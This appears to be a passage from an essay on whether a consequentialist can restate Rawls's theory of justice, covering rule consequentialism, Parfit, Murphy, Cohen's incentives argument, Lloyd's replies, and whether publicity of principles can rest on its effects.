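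Her other option is to treat the way a harm comes about as part of the outcome. If she counts each execution as worse than ten road deaths, the 500 executions outweigh the 5,000 lives saved, and she can reject the death penalty for drunk driving. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that giving extra weight to official harms may be just a more sophisticated form of consequentialism. This weighting works better here than in the dissident's case, where the government had to weigh its own violation against those of a later government. Executions are official harms and road deaths are not, so everyone can use the same ranking.

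The review describes officials who deliberately stand by while part of the population murders women, children and old people. This hardly seems less serious than sending soldiers to do it, so the extra weight must depend not only on who does the killing but also on why officials failed to prevent it.

A larger problem is that the consequentialist has to stop judging institutions only by what people get from them. Being executed is not obviously worse for the victim than dying in a crash, so a consequentialist who rejects the death penalty in this example has to say that an outcome can be worse even though everybody faces a lower risk of death. She could defend fair opportunity in the same way, by counting it as bad in itself when family background closes a career to someone. The reformed society could then be better even though people have less at every point in the line.

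Both judgments are plausible, and someone who makes them can still choose whichever institutions have the best outcomes. But she needs a reason why an execution should count for more than ten deaths on the road. Pogge's reason is that citizens are responsible for what they do to one another through their laws. If she accepts this reason, she is ranking outcomes by a view about how citizens may treat each other, so her ranking no longer explains why the execution is unjust.

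## Would a consequentialist version govern only institutions, or every choice?

Pogge's examples all concern laws and institutions, and Rawls applies his principles of justice only to these. A consequentialist has no obvious reason to stop there. If an outcome is better when the worst-off group has more, then a surgeon can also make the outcome better or worse by the salary she decides to ask for. Halliday (2013), in *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*, quotes Rawls's warning that principles for institutions "must not be confused with the principles which apply to individuals". *Institutions and Social Justice* explains that Rawls for the most part asks individuals only to comply with just institutions and support them. He does not make each person responsible for reducing inequality.

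To keep this division, a consequentialist must justify it by its outcomes. Rawls himself offered such a justification sixteen years before *A Theory of Justice*.

### The judge and the legislator

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, defends utilitarianism against the charge that it would permit punishing innocent people. He imagines a boy who asks his father why J was put in jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father will say that it protects good people from bad ones. A judge should reason as the father does about J, by looking back at what the defendant did. A legislator should look ahead to the effects of having a system of punishment. Utilitarian arguments can therefore justify the system without permitting judges to use them in court.

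Promises work in a similar way. The point of promising is to give up the freedom to reconsider, so that other people can make plans. Someone who breaks a promise and explains only that this seemed best on the whole doesn't understand what a promise is. Rawls compares such a person to a batter who asks for four strikes instead of three because four would be best on this occasion. The rules of baseball create the game, and without them nobody could strike out or steal a base. Rawls calls an activity with rules of this kind a practice. Rules of thumb, by contrast, only summarize what has usually worked, and people may ignore them in unusual cases.

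E. F. Carritt, a critic of utilitarianism, suggested that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man to stop a wave of cruel crimes if everyone could be convinced he was guilty. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do this. He imagines an institution called "telishment", which allows senior judges and ministers to frame an innocent person during a crime wave whenever they think it would benefit society. Nobody could easily check these officials. Citizens would not know whether a convict was guilty, or whether they might be next. Rawls concludes that a utilitarian is very unlikely to find such an institution justified.

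A consequentialist can replace utility with the three-step ranking (liberty, then opportunity, then leximin). The right institutions are those whose general acceptance leads to the highest-ranked outcome, and officials act rightly when they follow the rules of those institutions. This supports her earlier answer about the innocent dissident, that a good constitution would not let officials make such calculations.

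The answer applies to little of private life. Rawls thought that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life, and that his argument suits law better than morality in general. For example, a doctor's contract is part of a practice, but no rule of that practice determines how much pay she should ask for.

### Does the view collapse?

The theory just described is a form of rule consequentialism, which selects rules by their consequences and judges acts by those rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, most moral philosophers since the early 1970s have thought rule consequentialism faces a fatal dilemma.

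Suppose an official knows that imprisoning an innocent dissident would lead to the best outcome. If rules have to produce the best consequences, "never imprison the innocent, except in cases like this" seems better than "never imprison the innocent". The same reasoning adds an exception for every other case where breaking a rule would do more good. The rules then require exactly what people would do if they judged each act by its outcome, so the theory collapses into that simpler one. If the consequentialist refuses to add the exceptions, she forbids acts that would produce the best outcome, although good outcomes were her reason for having rules.

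The philosopher Brad Hooker, who wrote the entry, replies to the charge of collapse by distinguishing compliance with a rule from acceptance of it. People who accept a rule also form expectations about each other, and somebody has to teach it to them. If people knew that everyone was ready to make endless exceptions, they could no longer rely on each other. Long and demanding codes are also harder to teach. In one of Hooker's examples, a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people accepted it, but the burden of teaching it would be 7 units, compared with 1 for the simple code, so the simple code is better by 1 unit overall.

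Hooker assumes that each new generation learns the code and that the overwhelming majority, perhaps 90 percent, accept it. If everyone accepted it, society would not need rules about punishment. Rawls, by contrast, mainly asks which principles would suit a society where everyone complies.

This is a good reply, and it fits constitutions particularly well, because citizens have to know what officials may do to them. The other half of the dilemma is harder for a consequentialist who wants to restate Rawls. Hooker says that a rule consequentialist need not ultimately aim to maximize the good. She may want to act in ways that she can defend impartially, and believe that the best rules tell her how. She can then coherently follow a rule even when breaking it would do more good. But according to the encyclopedia, this defense looks weaker if her argument for the theory starts from a commitment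 to judging by consequences. Someone who thinks Rawls's institutions are right because their outcomes are good starts from that commitment.

She could fall back on the view, held by many consequentialists, that following the rules is the best way to make decisions but an act's outcome still determines whether it is right. If an official correctly judged that imprisoning the dissident would be best, doing so would then be right, though society would have good reason to train officials never to try it.

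Leximin also makes it harder for rule consequentialists to make an exception for disasters. Critics say that rule consequentialists would follow a rule even into catastrophe. Hooker replies that the best code includes a rule to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. This exception does not make rule consequentialism collapse into act consequentialism, because it applies only when much more good is at stake. But a leximin ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another, so a consequentialist who uses it needs a separate measure to distinguish a disaster from a slight loss to the worst off.

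### Parfit's Kantian contract

Parfit's route to rule consequentialism, in *On What Matters* (2011), begins with a contract. He revises an idea of Kant's to say that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. People can rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to will.
2. There are principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and everyone has the strongest impartial reasons to will these.
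3. No other reasons, such as self-interest or love for particular people, decisively outweigh these impartial reasons for anybody.
4. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles that make things go best.
5. Nobody could say the same of significantly worse principles, because some people would have both impartial and personal reasons to reject them.
6. So everyone ought to follow the principles that make things go best.

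The people in Parfit's argument know who they are, because he does not use a veil of ignorance. By the "best" outcome he means the one everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view, and he does not assume that this is the outcome with the largest sum of well-being. If leximin is the correct account of which outcome is best, the argument should lead to the principles whose acceptance makes the worst off as well off as possible.

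Leximin fits the fifth step well. Between Society A, at (10, 40), and Society B, at (9, 80), the people who would have 9 in B have a personal reason to reject it, and if A is the better outcome they also have an impartial reason. But leximin makes the third step much harder to believe. Someone who would have 80 in B needs sufficient reason to will A, and so to give up 40 units to spare another person the loss of one. In the country of fifty million, nearly everyone would need sufficient reason to fall from 50 to 6 so that one person could gain 0.001. Parfit can plausibly say that a person could rationally give up her life to save several strangers, but those strangers gain a great deal. A prioritarian ranking would make the third step easier to accept, because it never requires huge sacrifices from many people for one tiny gain.

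Even if the argument succeeds with leximin, it does not give consequentialists the foundation they want. On Parfit's view, people ought to follow these principles because everyone could rationally will them. Like the utilitarian Rawls whom Eyal described, the resulting theory gives a non-consequentialist reason for consequentialist principles.

### One set of principles or two?

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, rejects Rawls's division. He argues that the fundamental principles we use to design institutions must also apply to what people do. He calls this view monism and Rawls's view dualism. Murphy agrees that governments are often best placed to handle redistribution, since a tax system can secure justice with less burden on each person than private effort could. He thinks this makes institutions a useful means to justice, but gives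 no reason to suppose that separate basic principles govern them.

His argument is strongest where institutions are unjust. Suppose a woman has £1,000 to spare in a country that neglects its poor. If she spends it on a campaign for tax reform, the poorest people can expect to gain £300. If she gives it to them directly, they will gain £900. Rawls says that people have a duty to help bring about just institutions, so she seems to have a duty of justice to support the campaign, though she might still have a reason of charity to give the money away. This is strange if the campaign matters because it would help the poor. A Rawlsian could answer that a just tax system would also give the poor what they are owed as citizens, which a gift does not. That may be true, but a consequentialist who measures the outcome by how much the poor receive cannot use this answer.

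Monism therefore comes naturally to consequentialists. The earlier case of the doctor with too little antibiotic supports this, because a distribution is no worse when a doctor produces it than when a constitution does. Even a rule consequentialist is a monist in Murphy's sense. She can have different rules for tax officials and parents, but she chooses them all by the consequences of people accepting them. She then has to ask which rules about pay would be best for the worst off.

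### Cohen's incentives argument

In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Supporters of the cut said that talented people would produce more if they could keep more of their income, and that the poor would benefit. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, G. A. Cohen (1991) accepts both claims for the sake of argument, and he also accepts the difference principle. He asks how the talented could offer this argument to the poor, since higher taxes would hurt the poor only because the talented would choose to produce less. He compares the talented to a kidnapper who argues that parents should pay the ransom because children should be with their parents. The parents may have good reason to pay, but the argument doesn't justify the kidnapper's demand.

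Cohen sets aside people who are bluffing and would work just as hard after a tax rise. He also sets aside people whose jobs are so exhausting that without high pay they would be worse off than everyone else, since extra pay for them makes people more equal. He is interested in people who would still have better lives than most if they worked as hard for less pay, but who would choose not to.

The two societies illustrate his point if we treat their numbers as incomes again and suppose the better-off group consists of talented people.

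| What talented people do | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work less, because taxes leave everyone with the same income | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Work harder for high pay, with the taxes that most help the worse off (A) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Work hardest for very high pay, with lower taxes (B) | 9 | 80 | 89 |
| Work as hard as in B for equal pay | 44.5 | 44.5 | 89 |

The worse-off group can get at most 10 if talented people insist on extra pay, but 44.5 if they don't. The last row is feasible given the country's land, machines and skills. Suppose training and harder work are a burden that 9 units of income would offset. Then giving the worse-off group 40 and the talented 49 would leave the two groups equally well off overall.

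Cohen distinguishes two readings of the claim that an inequality is "necessary" to help the worst off. On the lax reading, an inequality is necessary if the worst off would have less without it, given how talented people will actually behave. This reading allows A. The strict reading rules out A because it requires the inequality to be necessary whatever people choose.

Cohen argues that Rawls is committed to the strict reading. Rawls says that citizens of a just society act from its principles in their daily lives, and he compares them to a family whose members do not want to gain unless the others gain too. In Cohen's example, two brothers in New York are at levels 6 and 5. They could move to Chicago and have 10 and 6, or to Boston and have 8 and 7. Both would gain in Chicago, but if the better-off brother insisted on going there, he would show rather little concern for the other. Boston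 is the better choice under leximin, although the total is higher in Chicago.

A just society would therefore need what Cohen calls an ethos, a set of shared attitudes about what pay is fair to ask for. He imagines a doctor who could get £40,000 a year for a hospital job, although £15,000 would cover what she strictly needs and any special burdens of the work. If she sincerely believes in the difference principle, she should take the £15,000 and leave £25,000 for other uses. She would not have to think about the poor in every economic decision, because the ethos would have become a habit. Not every doctor would have to share it, since nine of ten such doctors would still release £225,000 a year.

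If people had this ethos, much of the conflict between the difference principle and total welfare would disappear. The worst-off do far better in the last row of the table than in any other, and total income there is as large as in B. If an extra unit of income does more for a poor person than for a rich one, total well-being is higher than in B.

Cohen does not require people to do everything they can for the worst off. He accepts Scheffler's idea that each person has a right to give some extra weight to her own interests, though he doubts that a modest right could justify great inequality. Someone who judges each act by its outcome cannot accept this right, because Scheffler introduced it as a departure from consequentialism. A rule consequentialist can allow something similar if a more demanding code would be too hard to teach.

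### Rawlsian replies, and who can use them

Lloyd (2025), in *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, answers Cohen on Rawls's behalf. She argues that the difference principle aims at mutual benefit, not at giving the least advantaged as much as possible. People who produce more for others should therefore also gain from doing so, and pay that only covered their costs would not satisfy the principle. A consequentialist who uses leximin cannot give this answer, because she does aim to make the lowest position as high as possible. It is also unclear that mutual benefit requires unequal pay. In the example, both groups get 44.5 when everyone works hard for equal pay, far more than the 4 they would get if nobody worked hard.

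Lloyd's argument about background justice is more useful to a consequentialist. Rawls held that the fairness of a whole economy depends on the combined effect of countless transactions, which no individual can foresee. Parents who leave money to their children, for example, cannot predict how everyone's bequests together will affect the next generation. He concluded that no workable rules for everyday economic decisions would prevent unjust results, so institutions have to correct those results and leave people free to pursue their own aims. A consequentialist can accept this argument as readily as Rawls can, because it is about what works.

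But it does not defeat Cohen's proposal. A doctor who takes £15,000 instead of £40,000 does not have to predict anything, as long as the government collects the difference and spends it as it spends other taxes. People could also follow a simpler and less demanding norm, such as never asking for more than twice what the worse-off group gets. Suppose talented people worked less hard under this norm than in B, so that the total fell from 89 to 60. The worse-off group would then have 20, twice as much as in A, and the better-off group would have 40, no less than in A.

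Lloyd also points out that Cohen considers people who already have their skills. The doctor can work for less now, but she might never have trained without the prospect of high pay. If society then withholds that pay, the poor may get cheaper health care today but have fewer doctors in thirty years. This should matter to a consequentialist, because leximin applies to lifetime prospects, including those of people who are not yet working. Cohen could answer that students in a just society would share the ethos too, and that pay could cover the cost of their training. Whether enough of them would still choose medicine is a factual question, and nobody has tested it by running a modern economy this way.

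Rawls counts the free choice of occupation among the primary goods, so a government may not order anyone to become a surgeon. Cohen agrees that the doctor should not be forced to take the job, and asks only how she can use her freedom justly. A consequentialist who ranks liberty first can likewise forbid forced labor while criticizing people who hold out for more money.

Lloyd thinks such criticism would be a mistake. In her example, a singer called Zelda attracts generous customers to a nightclub, so waiters and restroom attendants get larger tips when she performs. Zelda keeps her church's accounts without pay and will sing more often only if the club pays her enough to hire a bookkeeper for the church. She isn't greedy, and she has values of her own. Rawls wants just institutions to leave people free to pursue such aims without always asking what would most help the worst off.

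A utilitarian could count Zelda's frustration if she had to give up her church work, but under leximin it doesn't matter as long as she remains better off than the restroom attendants. A leximin consequentialist can therefore defend her freedom only as part of a code that benefits people at the bottom in the long run, perhaps because singers who always have to justify themselves will eventually stop singing. Rawls does not need to show that there is such a benefit.

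In practice the disagreement may be small for now. Cohen says it would be "reckless" to abolish incentives in a society where talented people expect them, because the poor would suffer. A consequentialist would give a government the same advice. But unlike Rawls, she would also have to tell talented people that they could make the outcome much better by expecting less.

### Can publicity rest on its effects?

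Lloyd mentions publicity as one of Rawls's reasons for not giving individuals the task of securing background justice. People can check whether a doctor has paid her taxes, but it is much harder to tell whether she asks for £40,000 because her work is exhausting or because she wants a larger house. Rawls requires that everyone be able to know the principles of justice and know that others accept them, and in his later work he also wants citizens to be able to know the full justification for them.

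The best outcome may depend on people believing a moral theory other than consequentialism. The classical utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Sen and Williams called the political version "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because in it a small elite applies the theory to people who do not share it.

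Leximin can lead to the same result. Suppose the government in Society A teaches everyone that people morally deserve whatever the market pays them. Ministers know this is false by their own standard, but talented people who believe it work harder and pay their taxes more willingly, so the two groups end up with 11 and 45 instead of 10 and 40. Since both groups gain, leximin favors the lie.

The obvious reply is that people may find out. If exposure would destroy trust and reduce the lowest position to 5, then the expected lowest position with a probability p of exposure is

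11(1 − p) + 5p = 11 − 6p

This is more than 10 if p is below one in six. Governments are often too confident that they can keep secrets, and a policy that lasts for generations gives people a long time to discover the truth. Officials who hide their reasons also lose the chance to hear why they are wrong. These are strong arguments for openness in most cases, but the ministers may still lie if the risk really is small.

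Rule consequentialism is of limited help here. People cannot accept rules they have never heard of, so the rules have to be public, but the reason for choosing them need not be. Ministers could teach "people deserve what they earn" as a rule without revealing that they chose it using the leximin ranking.

The argument about telishment has a similar gap. In Carritt's example, everyone believes the innocent man is guilty. Citizens will fear telishment only if they know officials have the power to do it. Rawls could assume in 1955 that they would know, because he defined a practice as having publicly known rules. A consequentialist who relies on his argument to rule out *secret* punishment of the innocent therefore takes for granted that the rules are public.

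Eyal's answer is that publicity makes institutions more stable and so lets people enjoy their benefits for longer. This also holds only where openness is more stable than deception. If citizens would support their institutions more firmly because they believed a comforting falsehood, the same reasoning implies that they should be deceived.

The consequentialist's best defense of publicity is to count openness as part of a good outcome. Public recognition as an equal is among the primary goods, which Rawls uses to measure advantage. Ministers who think that only they can handle the truth do not recognize other citizens as equals, even if nobody finds out. The people with an income of 11 then lack the recognition that the people with 10 have, so the honest society may be better even for those with 11.

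If a consequentialist defends publicity by treating recognition as one primary good among others, a lie that raised the lowest income from 10 to 30 might be worth telling. She could prevent this by giving publicity the same priority as the basic liberties, but she would then have to explain why no gain in income could make up for a deception that its victims never notice. Rawls can say that citizens who force rules on one another owe each other the real reasons for them, regardless of what a deception would achieve.
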